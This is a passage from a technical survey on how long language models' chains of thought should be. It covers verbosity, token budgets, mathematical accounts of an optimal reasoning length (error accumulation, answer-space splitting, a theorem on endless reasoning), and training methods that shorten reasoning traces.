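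Model size may affect the best length only by making questions easier. Wu and colleagues define difficulty by how often a given model fails, so the same question is less difficult for the 72-billion-parameter model. If easier questions have shorter best lengths, the best length will also be shorter for larger models. Comparing the models on questions that each solves equally often would show whether size has a separate effect.

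Wu and colleagues also found that the 72-billion-parameter model's solutions of the best length were up to 40 points more accurate than its longest ones. Part of that lead is probably luck, because they picked the best length after seeing the scores.

A rough calculation shows how large that part could be. Suppose length made no difference, and every group had the same true accuracy $p$. With eight groups, each containing the equivalent of $n$ independent answers, the best group would on average beat the longest by about

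$$1.42\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For $p=0.6$ and $n=30$, that is 13 points. Each model produced 1,800 solutions, but the 60 solutions to each question tend to be right or wrong together, so they are equivalent to far fewer independent answers. Luck alone would therefore explain perhaps a third of the 40 points.

Difficulty probably explains some of the rest because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, each length group in this comparison contains a different mix of questions. The remainder after both corrections could still be substantial, but the published figures aren't enough to estimate it.

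### Verbosity as a habit

Larger or more accurate models do not always write less, because some models are wordier than others. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026) measured this wordiness on puzzles that require a known amount of work. Each puzzle describes several people, lists a series of conditional changes and asks about one person at the end. The workload $W$ is the number of conditions to check plus the number of changes in the statements that affect that person. A model's overhead is the average of $T/W$, where $T$ is the number of tokens it writes on a puzzle.

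Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the best length grows with the number of changes to track. Across 25 models, the overhead ranged from 13.7 to 127.0 tokens per change, a ninefold difference.

A model can have low overhead and still be wrong, so it is more informative to compare models with similar accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles using an average of 6,232 tokens, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 75% using an average of 14,416. Gemini often ran out of its 32,768 tokens but was usually right when it finished, so a higher limit might have increased both its accuracy and its average token use.

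Models that are wordy on one kind of task tend to be wordy on others. Kaiser and colleagues ranked 14 open models by overhead, measured as the length of their responses relative to a concise correct answer from another model, on four tests covering puzzles, arithmetic, proofs and logic grids. The median correlation between two tests' rankings was 0.73, compared with 0.34 for rankings by accuracy. A model's typical response length therefore reflects the model as much as the problem, and one model can write much more than another without needing more reasoning.

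Huang and colleagues' programming results fit this. On HumanEval Pro, their four reasoning models all scored between 76.0% and 77.1%, but their median trace length ranged from about 2,400 to 3,300 tokens. On MBPP Pro, R1-Distill-Llama-70B wrote a median of about 1,450 tokens and scored 65.7%, while Qwen3-32B scored 68.1% with no reasoning.

### Tight budgets on four commercial models

Models also seem to differ greatly in how much a token limit hurts their performance. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) gave AIME problems to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. They recorded how many tokens each model used without a limit, then allowed it 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number. They call the unlimited amount "optimal", although it is only what the model happened to use.

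The models had to reason in code, in plain-language comments, in both, or in an ordinary chain of thought, or else answer without reasoning. With 30% of its usual tokens, Grok solved 80% to 90% of the problems in every condition with reasoning. GPT-5.1 solved 10% to 27%. DeepSeek solved 7% with a chain of thought and 47% without reasoning, and its other results fell in between. With 10% of its tokens, Grok still solved 83% with a chain of thought, while GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek solved none.

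Every reported score is a rounded multiple of 1/30, so each was probably measured on 30 problems. If so, Grok's 83% has a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 93%, and its lead over GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek is far too large to be due to chance.

The lead is harder to interpret, because the limit differs from a cut in a truncation experiment. *Broken Chains* describes a cap on tokens but no step that closes the reasoning and asks for an answer. A response that reaches the cap before stating an answer presumably counts as wrong, even if the model could have answered correctly at that point. Any model that puts its answer last would then be expected to score near zero. Verma's caps on Qwen3-8B had the same effect.

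The same problem undermines the conclusion in *Broken Chains* that incomplete reasoning actively misleads a model. When limited to half its usual tokens, DeepSeek solved 17% of the problems with a chain of thought and 53% with no reasoning. But a model told to give only its answer finishes almost at once, while a chain of thought may get cut off before any answer appears. Forcing the model to answer from the same unfinished traces would show whether they mislead it.

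The 53% is also suspiciously high. On HMMT, another school competition, DeepSeek scored at most 10% with no reasoning and no limit. Either it had memorized some of the AIME answers, or AIME was much easier for it, or it reasoned despite the instruction not to.

Grok may have done better because its traces contain a lot of spare text, or because it writes more briefly when space is short. The token limit may also not have restricted it as tightly. Providers differ in how their software handles hidden reasoning, and *Broken Chains* reports no check that hidden reasoning counted towards the limit for all four models. That needs checking first, because scoring 83% on AIME with a tenth of the usual tokens would be remarkable.

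With 30% of its tokens, Gemini solved 43% of the problems when it reasoned in code and none when it reasoned in prose comments. The paper suggests that unfinished code keeps more of its meaning than unfinished prose. A simpler explanation is that the experimenters ran the programs and took the answer from the output. A short program can leave long calculations to the computer, so less of the work has to fit within the token limit.

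### Size, training and protocol

Few of these comparisons isolate a single cause. Wu and colleagues come closest to isolating size, since they compare models within one series. Isolating training requires models of the same size that were trained differently, and Lee and colleagues' set contains several such pairs. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 have the same number of parameters and the same base model, but only R1 had extensive training in reasoning. As a group, the reasoning models had longer best lengths than the ordinary ones. This is partly unavoidable, because reasoning models write longer responses and the best length has to be one the model actually writes.

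Training seems to influence typical reasoning length more than model size does. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B were both trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. In Huang and colleagues' tests, their median traces were within about 100 tokens of each other on both sets of programming tasks, although the Llama model is more than twice as large. Qwen3-32B, which is the same size as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B but was trained differently, wrote about 700 to 800 tokens more than that model.

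Zhai and colleagues also credit training for the differences between their four models, but their results support this only weakly. They list DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B as trained with the same method, reinforcement learning on right answers. On MATH-500, though, QwQ's redundancy is far above R1's and almost identical to Qwen3's, and when they discuss difficulty, they move QwQ into Qwen3's group. The models group more neatly by developer, with Alibaba's two at about 91% and DeepSeek's two between 61% and 69%. With only four models, we can't tell which of the many differences between the developers' methods is responsible.

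The reader, the model that answers from the truncated reasoning, matters even more. On MATH-500, the four models' redundancy spans 30 points when each answers from its own prefixes. When gpt-4o-mini answers from the same prefixes, Qwen3's redundancy falls by 60 points, and it goes from nearly tied for most redundant to least redundant. A ranking of models by how much they overthink can therefore depend on which model gives the forced answers.

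## Mathematical accounts of an optimal length

The optimal length of a chain of thought seems to rise with problem difficulty and fall with model size, though the measurements behind both patterns are noisy. Wu and colleagues derived the same patterns from a short calculation of how errors build up over the chain. A competing theory derives an optimal length from the number of possible answers instead. However, a theorem by Zhai and colleagues seems to show that a model trained only to be correct should never stop reasoning.

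### Errors that build up over steps

Suppose a problem consists of $T$ operations, such as additions, and a model carries them out in $N$ steps of $T/N$ operations each. In every step, the model copies out the next part of the problem and then solves it. Let $\sigma$ be the chance of an error in copying one token, and $E$ the chance of an error in solving one step. Wu and colleagues assume that a single error anywhere makes the final answer wrong, so accuracy is

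$$A(N)=\alpha\,[(1-\sigma)(1-E)]^N .$$

The factor $\alpha=(1-\sigma)^{2T}$ covers the copying that the model must do however it divides the problem. At each step, the model must also copy the previous step's result, which adds one more token, so $(1-\sigma)$ appears again inside the bracket.

With more steps, each one is easier, so $E$ falls. But there are also more steps to get right. In the simplest version of the model, both error rates are proportional to the amount of work:

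$$\sigma=\frac{T}{C},\qquad E=\frac{T}{NM}.$$

Here $M$ measures the model's capability, as the number of operations it can handle in one step, and $C$ is the largest problem size that its training covers. Setting the derivative of $\ln A(N)$ to zero gives

$$\ln(1-\sigma)+\ln\!\left(1-\frac{T}{NM}\right)+\frac{T/(NM)}{1-T/(NM)}=0 .$$

If $u$ stands for $1/(1-T/(NM))$, this becomes $-u\,e^{-u}=-(1-\sigma)/e$. The Lambert W function solves equations of this form, because $W(x)$ is by definition the number $w$ for which $we^w=x$. The best number of steps is therefore

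$$N^*=\frac{TZ}{M(Z+1)},\qquad Z=W_{-1}\!\left(-\frac{1-T/C}{e}\right).$$

$W_{-1}$ is the lower of the function's two real branches; the other would give a negative number of steps. The preprint's statement of the theorem misprints the argument of $W$ as $-1-T/(Ce)$, where the function has no real value, but the proof gives the formula above.

$N^*$ rises with $T$ and falls with $M$, which matches the two patterns. The formula also predicts that the best number of operations per step, $T/N^*$, rises with $T$.

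### How much splitting helps

With proportional errors, dividing the work more finely helps surprisingly little. Doubling the number of steps halves the chance of an error in each one, but there are twice as many of them. The expansion

$$N\ln\!\left(1-\frac{T}{NM}\right)=-\frac{T}{M}-\frac{T^2}{2M^2N}-\dots$$

shows that the largest term doesn't contain $N$ at all. Splitting reduces only the second-order term. Even without copying errors, accuracy could never exceed $e^{-T/M}$, which is 37% for a problem with $T=M$.

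Splitting helps much more if the chance of an error grows faster than the size of the step. That seems likely, since adding twelve numbers in one go is more than twelve times as error-prone as adding two. Wu and colleagues saw signs of this in the small models they trained. The training loss on the answers was about 10,000 times higher for steps with twelve additions than for steps with one. When loss is low, it is roughly the probability of a wrong token, so it would have been only about 12 times higher if errors grew in proportion to step size.

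To see the effect, suppose instead that

$$E=\left(\frac{T}{NM}\right)^2 .$$

The loss of log accuracy from solving the steps is then about $T^2/(M^2N)$, which does halve when $N$ doubles. Adding the copying loss of about $\sigma N$ and minimizing the sum gives

$$N^*\approx\frac{T}{M\sqrt{\sigma}} .$$

For $T=24$, $M=24$ and $\sigma=0.01$, that is 10 steps. The table compares the two kinds of error for these values, with $\alpha$ set to 1 because it scales every row equally.

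| Steps | Accuracy, proportional errors | Accuracy, squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 55% |
| 5 | 31% | 78% |
| 10 | 32% | 82% |
| 20 | 29% | 78% |
| 40 | 24% | 65% |

Both columns peak in the middle, but going from two steps to ten gains the model 27 points with squared errors and 7 with proportional errors. The peak is also broad. Using half or twice the best number of steps loses only four points, so an experiment would need thousands of answers to locate the best length precisely.

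Wu and colleagues extend their analysis to any error rate that falls with $N$ at a slowing pace. They prove that accuracy approaches zero in very long chains, and that $N^*$ cannot be smaller than the number of steps at which

$$E=1-\frac{1}{e^2(1-\sigma)} .$$

For small $\sigma$, this is the point where the model gets 86% of its steps wrong, so the bound is very loose. In the squared-error example, it is 1.1 steps, while the best number is 10. They infer that the best length rises with difficulty and falls with capability because the bound does, but that doesn't follow, since a quantity can fall while a loose lower bound on it rises. For error rates that vary randomly from step to step, they prove only that an upper bound on accuracy rises and then falls. The derivation of the two patterns is therefore solid for proportional errors but only suggestive for other kinds.

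The mathematical model also leaves out much of what people call overthinking. It varies how finely a language model divides a fixed amount of work and assumes that every step is necessary, so it doesn't cover traces in which the language model finds the answer and then checks it five times.

### Addition problems for small models

To test the theory, Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on addition problems that keep only the last digit of each result. A marker before the solution set how many additions each step should handle. For $5+(4+((2+1)+3))$, a model writes $2+1=3$, $3+3=6$, $4+6=0$ and $5+0=5$ when it handles one addition at a time, or $(2+1)+3=6$ and $5+(4+6)=5$ when it handles two. This design changes the number of steps without changing the problem, which is very hard to do with ordinary questions.

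The models had 5 to 9 layers and were trained on problems with 12 to 80 additions, solved 1 to 12 at a time. Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of steps increased. The number of steps that gave the highest accuracy was larger for longer problems and smaller for deeper models, as the theory predicts.

For problems with 24 additions, the published accuracies are 96% with 5 steps, 95% with 6, 94% with 8, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. The experimenters normally tested 100 questions for each combination, so the differences between 5, 6 and 8 steps could easily be chance, but the fall at 24 steps is real. Between 12 and 24 steps, each additional step reduced accuracy by about 2.2% of its remaining value, which suggests how large $\sigma$ might be in these models.

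The results supported the prediction about step size less well. In the version of their paper published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Wu and colleagues report the best number of steps for a six-layer model on problems of four sizes.

| Additions in the problem | 16 | 24 | 32 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best number of steps | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Additions per step | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
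| Best number of steps after self-correction training | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Additions per step after self-correction training | 8 | 12 | 11 | 8 |

In the theory, the best step size rises with problem size, but here it stays at about four additions. A copying error that doesn't depend on problem size would explain this, because the best step size in the squared-error formula is $M\sqrt{\sigma}$. The earlier preprint, however, reports larger best steps on harder problems, over a range that extends to 64 additions.

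The last two rows come from models whose training also included deliberate errors followed by corrections. The best number of steps roughly halved for these models, although one might expect a model that can repair its mistakes to tolerate more steps. Self-correction seems to have helped more with large steps, which raises $M$ in the formula, than with copying, which would lower $\sigma$ and lengthen the best chain.

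Training data also made a large difference. On problems with 32 and 64 additions, a six-layer model trained only on solutions of the best length beat a nine-layer model trained on solutions of all lengths. Wu and colleagues conclude that training data should suit the size of the model. However, both models chose their own step size in the test, and the nine-layer model had learned to use good and bad sizes equally often. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gap would remain if both models had to use the best length.

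### What a reward for correctness does to length

Reinforcement learning might correct a poor mixture of lengths by itself. Wu and colleagues describe a model that can choose among a finite set of lengths $N_1,\dots,N_k$ and earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it picks length $N_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, its average reward is

$$J=\sum_i \pi_i A(N_i).$$

Each $\pi_i$ depends on an adjustable score $\theta_i$, with higher scores making that length more likely. Training changes the scores in proportion to

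$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_i}=\pi_i\,\bigl(A(N_i)-J\bigr),$$

so the scores of lengths with above-average accuracy go up, and those of the others go down. Suppose a model starts by choosing equally among 5, 12 and 24 steps, with the accuracies measured above. The average is 84%, so training at first favours both 5 steps (96%) and 12 steps (89%). Once the average passes 89%, the 12-step solutions start to lose ground too. In the end, the model always uses the most accurate length.

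In the experiment, a GPT-2 model trained on an equal mixture of lengths moved almost entirely to 5-step solutions on problems with 24 additions. But 5 steps was both the most accurate and the shortest of the five lengths shown, so a process that simply favoured short solutions would have produced the same result. A better test would include lengths both shorter and longer than the most accurate one.

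Wu and colleagues also trained the chat model Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems, and its responses became shorter as its accuracy rose. So a reward for correctness doesn't always lengthen responses, though *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* notes that reinforcement learning tends to lengthen them.

The proof assumes that accuracy at each length stays the same during training. In practice, a model also gets better at the kinds of reasoning it practises, so the length that gives the highest accuracy can change. A model that starts with long traces might improve mainly at writing long traces.

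Wu and colleagues also used the theory to develop a way of voting among finished solutions. They group a model's solutions by number of lines, keep the three groups whose answers agree most, and take a majority vote among the solutions in those groups. On 100 GPQA questions, this beat an ordinary majority vote. They report in the published version that it also beat a vote among randomly chosen groups. One weakness is that the procedure sets no minimum group size. A group with only one solution counts as being in perfect agreement, so an unusually long or short solution can easily get into the vote.

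### Splitting up the possible answers

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, locate the difficulty in the number of possible answers instead of the number of operations. They treat answering a question as classification, meaning that the model has to pick one of $m$ options. Their theory says that its error rate is roughly

$$c\,m^{2/d}D^{-1/d},$$

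where $D$ is the number of training examples, $d$ is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary, and $c$ is a constant.

The number of options matters for two reasons. With more options, each has fewer training examples, so a new input tends to lie farther from the nearest example with the same answer. This distance grows as $m^{1/d}$. The regions belonging to different answers are also packed more tightly, so the model's predictions have to change more sharply between them. This sharpness also grows as $m^{1/d}$, so the product of the two grows as $m^{2/d}$.

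A chain of thought replaces one choice among many options with several choices among a few. Suppose there are $Q$ possible answers and the model reaches one of them through $N$ choices with $m$ options each, so that $m^N=Q$. The total error is at most the sum of the errors of the individual choices, which is proportional to $N m^{2/d}$. That sum is smallest when

$$m^*=e^{d/2},\qquad N^*=\frac{2}{d}\ln Q .$$

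The table works this out for 4,096 possible answers and $d=4$, so that each choice contributes $\sqrt m$ to the total.

| Steps | Options per step | Total error (relative) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 64.0 |
| 2 | 64 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 16 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 4 | 12.0 |
| 12 | 2 | 17.0 |

The formula gives 4.2 steps with 7.4 options each. For a given number of steps, the total is smallest when every step has the same number of options. For example, four steps with 8 options each give a smaller total than two steps with 2 options and two with 32, although both arrangements lead to 4,096 answers.

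Nadgir and colleagues describe extended "thinking" as adding more steps than the answers require, so that several paths lead to the same answer. Each step then chooses among fewer options. Lengthening a two-step chain to four steps would lower the error in this example from 16.0 to 11.3, but lengthening a four-step chain to twelve would raise it to 17.0. Whether more thinking helps therefore depends on how many options each step originally had.

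These ideas were tested on artificial problems in which a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, had to follow a tree of logical rules. Its error was lowest when the tree had the same number of branches at every level. As predicted, adding levels increased the error when there were few branches and reduced it when there were many.

The evidence for the error formula is mixed. When the researchers sorted a standard set of images into varying numbers of related groups, a network's error rose as a power law in the number of groups. The fit implied $d=6.45$, which they call close to an earlier estimate of $15\pm5$, although it is below that range.

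In tests on language models, different prompts were used to vary the length of reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B made the fewest errors at intermediate lengths on GSM8K and MATH-500. For DeepSeek-V3 on AIME problems, a pattern appeared only after the problems were divided into four groups, with boundaries chosen to give the clearest signal. Even then, the group with the longest reasoning had no clear optimum. The paper acknowledges that these experiments do not prove that an optimal length exists.

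The formula, taken literally, also predicts too little reasoning. GPQA questions have four options, so the best number of steps is $(2/d)\ln 4$, or about $2.8/d$. That exceeds one step only if $d$ is below 2.8, and according to the theory, reasoning hurts when there are few possible answers. But reasoning clearly helped Qwen3 on GPQA in Caldarella and colleagues' tests. $Q$ could instead count all the intermediate results that a model has to distinguish, not just the four options, but nobody knows that number for a real question.

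Nadgir and colleagues argue that larger models have shorter optimal lengths because they capture more of the relevant directions in the input, which raises their effective $d$ and lowers $(2/d)\ln Q$. But a higher $d$ also raises the error $c\,(m^2/D)^{1/d}$ whenever the number of training examples $D$ exceeds $m^2$. By the formula alone, the larger model would usually be less accurate, so its better performance must come from something the formula leaves out.

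Nadgir and colleagues argue that the theory by Wu and colleagues depends on specific assumptions about how error grows with difficulty, whereas theirs needs only general scaling laws. But both theories get their optimum from a fixed error added at each step. For Wu and colleagues, this error is $\sigma$. If it were zero, accuracy would keep rising as the model divided the problem more finely. For Nadgir and colleagues, the fixed error comes from applying the power law to steps with very few options. When $m=1$, there is only one option and so no possible mistake, but the formula still gives an error of $cD^{-1/d}$. If the error were proportional to $m^{2/d}-1$ instead, a step with one option would add no error, the total would fall with every additional step, and there would be no optimum.

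The small transformers got worse when they had to take extra steps with few options, so the fixed penalty was real for them. Neither theory shows how large that penalty is in a reasoning model.

### A theorem about endless reasoning

Zhai and colleagues prove a theorem, which they interpret as explaining why reasoning models write so much. In their setting, a model must make $K$ successful advances to solve a problem. At each moment, it can stop and answer, do something idle such as restating a result, or attempt an advance, which succeeds with probability $p$. The reward is 1 if the model has made at least $K$ successful advances when it stops and 0 otherwise, regardless of length.

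According to the theorem, a policy, meaning a rule for choosing what to do next, cannot be optimal if its expected length is finite. Zhai and colleagues conclude from this that overthinking is the optimal behaviour under any reward that depends only on correctness, whatever the model or training method.

A simple counterexample, however, is the policy "attempt advances until $K$ of them have succeeded, then stop". It always earns the full reward, so no policy can earn more, and its expected length is finite. It needs $K/p$ attempts on average, which is 12 if the problem takes three advances and each attempt succeeds a quarter of the time.

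The policy works only if the model can tell when an advance has succeeded. The theorem's setup lets the model base each action on the trace so far, but doesn't specify whether the trace records which attempts succeeded. The proof assumes at some points that it does and at others that it doesn't.

The proof is an attempt to construct a better policy from any policy of finite expected length. The new policy copies the old one, except that it continues until it has $K$ successes whenever the old one would stop with fewer. This rule requires the model to keep count of its successes. The next step is an argument that the old policy must sometimes fail: if it makes $n$ attempts, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, so all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. That is true only if the decision to stop doesn't depend on the successes. A policy that stops at the $K$th success,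 for example, can never stop after only failures.

The improved policy in the proof is a counterexample. It succeeds with certainty, which makes it optimal. It adds at most $K/p$ attempts, on average, to a policy with finite expected length, so its own expected length is also finite.

The theorem does hold if progress is completely hidden. A model that can't tell whether it has succeeded always gains something from another attempt, so for every stopping point there is a later one with a higher expected reward. The only policy that reaches the maximum never stops, and so never gives an answer. The gains also shrink quickly. If one advance is enough and each attempt succeeds half the time, the chance of failure after ten attempts is about 0.1%, and an eleventh attempt would lower it by only 0.05 percentage points. A difference that small would be very hard to detect in training.

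Real models are somewhere in between. They can often recognize a right answer by checking it, but Lorup found that wrong answers stop changing almost as early as right ones, so models often misjudge whether they have finished. An imperfect view of progress would justify some extra checking, particularly on hard problems, but not endless reasoning.

Zhai and colleagues suggest that only the limit on context length keeps real traces finite. But five out of six traces in Lorup's hard set ended by themselves within 32K tokens. This suggests that something other than the limit usually ends the reasoning, though it doesn't refute the theorem, because trained models aren't perfectly optimal.

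A weaker claim still holds, which is that a reward for correctness alone permits verbose overthinking but doesn't require it. Once a model has settled on the right answer, it gets the same reward whether it stops immediately or writes another thousand redundant tokens first. A small length penalty would be enough to favor stopping. This is a reasonable explanation of why training doesn't remove redundant text, but something else must explain why models start writing it.

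### Whether extra steps can do harm

Wu and colleagues prove that training with a reward for correctness leads a model to the best length, while Zhai and colleagues say that the same reward makes endless reasoning optimal. This apparent contradiction comes mainly from different assumptions about what an extra step can do. In the first account, every step risks a fatal error, so the reward already penalizes long traces because they are less accurate. In the second, a failed attempt to advance does no harm, and the model never loses progress. If every step carried even a small risk of spoiling the solution, endless reasoning would no longer be optimal.

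A simple model can combine the two cases. Suppose that each additional step corrects a wrong answer with probability $r$ and spoils a right one with probability $s$. If the current answer is right with probability $a$, one more step changes that probability by

$$r(1-a)-sa ,$$

which is positive only when

$$a<\frac{r}{r+s}.$$

If steps never do harm, $s=0$ and more reasoning helps until the answer is certain to be right, as in the setting of Zhai and colleagues. If steps never correct anything, $r=0$ and the model should stop as soon as it has an answer. With $r=2\%$ and $s=0.5\%$, the threshold is 80%. Another step then raises expected accuracy by half a percentage point on a hard problem where the current answer is right 60% of the time, but lowers it by about 0.4 points on an easy one where the current answer is right 95% of the time.

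In real traces, models both correct wrong answers and abandon right ones. When Mo and colleagues' stopping rule ended the reasoning too early, continuing would have corrected far more answers than it spoiled, while Caldarella and colleagues found many traces in which a model abandoned a right answer. For a sum like 2 plus 3, the probabilities of both are presumably close to zero. A reward for correctness then has almost no effect on length, which fits the twelve extra solutions that QwQ wrote.

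The values of $r$ and $s$ probably also change during a trace. If a model tends to find its easiest corrections first while the risk of a slip stays the same, accuracy will rise and then fall, even on a single problem.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* gives some evidence about the kind of error that extra length introduces. It compares several models trained with different methods of controlling length, and finds that accuracy in both mathematics and programming was highest at an intermediate length. But the most common answer over repeated attempts was correct more often as length increased, even where the accuracy of single attempts had levelled off or fallen. The additional errors must therefore have been scattered over many wrong answers rather than concentrated on one. Random slips, like the copying errors in the theory of Wu and colleagues, would produce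 this pattern, but a systematic tendency to reason towards the same mistake would not.

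## Training models to reason more briefly

Stopping rules lose accuracy because an unfinished trace rarely shows whether its answer is final. Another way to test whether a model needs the redundant text is to train it to write shorter traces. If it doesn't need the text, it should solve as many problems as before. In most experiments it solves nearly as many, but it no longer solves some of the problems that need the longest reasoning.

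### Learning from the shortest right attempts

Concise-9B, Lorup's shorter-writing version of Qwen3.5-9B, comes from a procedure that never rewards brevity directly. Each round has three steps:

1. The model makes four attempts at each of 3,000 problems, with a budget of 8,000 tokens per attempt. It also reads its four attempts and works out the answer again, twice.
2. Lorup keeps the two shortest attempts that finished naturally with the right answer. A selection of the correct reworked answers makes up another 9% of the training examples.
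3. Fine-tuning on these examples makes the model more likely to write text like them.

The new model then produces the attempts for the next round. Concise-9B is the result of two rounds.

Lorup compared the two models on 8,983 problems not used in training, with a thinking budget of 32K tokens. Concise-9B used 34% fewer tokens than the original and scored 82.0%, against the original's 82.2%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.77 to +0.36 percentage points.

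On the hard and confirmation sets, 86% of the tokens saved were slack, the thinking after the answer was fixed. Average slack fell from 7,506 tokens to 3,692, while the thinking before the answer was fixed fell only from 5,137 to 4,538. Slack made up 59% of the original traces, so it would have accounted for 59% of the saving if the model had shortened every part by the same proportion.

Traces too short to test count as having no slack, and Concise-9B has twice as many of them, which could distort the estimate of slack's share of the saving. But on problems where both models finished naturally after at least 4,096 tokens, that share was even higher, at 93%.

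Concise-9B also reaches its answers sooner. On the hard set, Lorup compared Concise-9B's answer to each problem with the one the original model gave when forced to answer at the same length. The original was right on 866 problems and Concise-9B on 930. Models do somewhat better when they stop on their own than when they are forced to answer, which explains about 19 of the 64 extra correct answers. The other 45 are some evidence that the training also made the necessary reasoning more direct.

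The loss appears when both models' unfinished traces can run to 80K tokens. The original model gained 32 right answers on the hard set with the extra length, while Concise-9B gained only 11, which left it 25 problems behind out of 1,276 (95% interval 1 to 49). Fifteen of those 25 were among the 279 competition problems. The 8,000-token limit on training attempts may be part of the reason, since Concise-9B never trained on a longer solution.

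The same recipe saved only 1% to 4% of the tokens on Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model from another developer. Olmo already wrote shorter traces, at 9,800 tokens each on a set of problems where Qwen3.5-9B wrote 16,000. Lorup suggests that the variation among a model's own attempts limits how much the method can save. If so, the method would also save little on a model that pads all its attempts equally, however much padding there is.

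### Cutting the training traces

Lorup's training examples all end where the model stopped on its own. In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) used the truncation evidence more directly. They cut each example at its sufficient prefix, added the answer and trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the result.

One experiment fine-tuned a model on 900 traces cut just after the sufficient prefix and 400 full traces from problems that had no early answer. The model's reasoning did not get shorter. Even on the training problems, it grew from 6,505 tokens to 7,174. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token equal weight, and the tokens that end the reasoning and state the answer made up only 0.34% of the total, so training mostly reinforced reasoning the model could already produce. Giving the final tokens more weight did shorten the traces, but accuracy fell by 4 points when they were 13% shorter and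 by 24 points when they were 49% shorter.

Their main method changes the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each token. They averaged the activations from after the model had become confident of the right answer and subtracted the average of the earlier activations. The model finishes sooner when this difference, called the *halt vector*, is added to its activations as it writes. They then trained the model on full traces from 24 problems to produce the shifted activations by itself, mainly from the sufficient prefix onward.

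This training cut thinking by 20% to 24% on five test sets, while accuracy changes ranged from −2.0 to +2.7 points. The model shortened its reasoning more on problems where its traces were more redundant (correlation 0.70, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.85), so it had learned something about when to stop, not only to write less overall.

With 150 training problems instead of 24, the saving almost disappeared. Jayabahu and Adeleke attribute this to the model learning to copy the long traces, so they deleted everything after the sufficient prefix. The saving returned to 23%, but accuracy on 100 new problems fell from 84.5% to 73.3%. On AMC, another American school competition, accuracy fell by 4 points, and the model finished 79% of its traces within 16,000 tokens, down from 89% before training. Using the cut traces without the halt vector reduced thinking by less than 1%.

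A likely reason for the lost accuracy is that the sufficient prefix can be identified only in hindsight. A trace cut there may break off in the middle of a calculation, with nothing in the text to show that the model can already answer correctly. A model trained on such traces learns to stop early without learning to recognize when it has reasoned enough to answer correctly.

### Practising answers from partial traces

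A model can also learn to answer from a cut trace without learning to stop at the cut. Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, start with two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, stays unchanged and writes a full trace $r$ and an answer $y$ to problem $x$. Software then keeps a random share of the trace, anywhere from none to all of it. The other copy, the student, learns to give the teacher's answer from this prefix $\bar r$ by minimizing

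$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{teacher}}(y\mid x,r)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(y\mid x,\bar r)\bigr).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities for the answer tokens are from the teacher's, and is zero when they match. The method doesn't use an answer key, so the student also learns the teacher's wrong answers.

The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy before and after training. Each column shows results for a separate student, trained and tested on the same kind of problem. Dolci is a collection of harder mathematics problems.

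| Thinking budget | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 26.3% → 63.5% | 21.2% → 25.8% | 9.3% → 11.8% |
| 512 tokens | 83.2% → 92.1% | 45.4% → 58.0% | 11.5% → 15.5% |
| 2,048 tokens | 93.6% → 93.8% | 80.8% → 85.6% | 17.2% → 19.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 94.5% → 93.6% | 91.4% → 91.2% | 34.2% → 24.2% |
| Mean tokens in right traces (largest budget) | 783 → 247 | 2,810 → 1,570 | 6,915 → 3,328 |

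The training objective covers only the answer, but the student's reasoning also got much shorter. This makes the gains at small budgets hard to interpret, because the student is tested on traces it writes itself. Its correct traces on GSM8K now average 247 tokens, so many will be finished or nearly finished when a small budget runs out. Giving both models the same partial traces would show how much better the student has become at answering from incomplete reasoning.

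On Dolci, accuracy at the largest budget fell by ten points. The original model needed almost 7,000 tokens for its correct answers, so a random prefix usually ends long before the answer is available, which trains the student to guess. A student trained on the easier GSM8K problems did better on Dolci, scoring 39.3% at the largest budget, but lost five points on MATH-500.

Some of the gains are too large to come from better use of partial reasoning. Phi-4-mini-reasoning went from 56.2% to 87.8% on MATH-500 after training on its own answers to number puzzles, which can hardly have taught it that much mathematics. More likely, the original model often failed to give its answer in the required format, since Silvestri and Cetin cleaned up badly formatted answers before training on them.

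### Rewards that depend on length

Reinforcement learning can make length part of the score. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, use a hard limit of $L$ tokens:

$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the first } L \text{ tokens contain the right final answer,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

ThinkPrune trains models in rounds, lowering the limit on response length from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. A 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model ended up writing about a third as much with no loss of accuracy, but QwQ-32B lost about three points on average and six on AIME. Unlike QwQ, the small model had not already been through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on problems with known answers usually improves a model that hasn't had it, which can hide the accuracy lost by shortening its reasoning. DeepScaleR, the same small model after extensive reinforcement learning,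 lost 2.5 points under the same limits.

A more common approach adds a length term $r^{\text{len}}$ to the reward for a right answer, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$r_i=r_i^{\text{acc}}+\lambda\,r_i^{\text{len}}.$$

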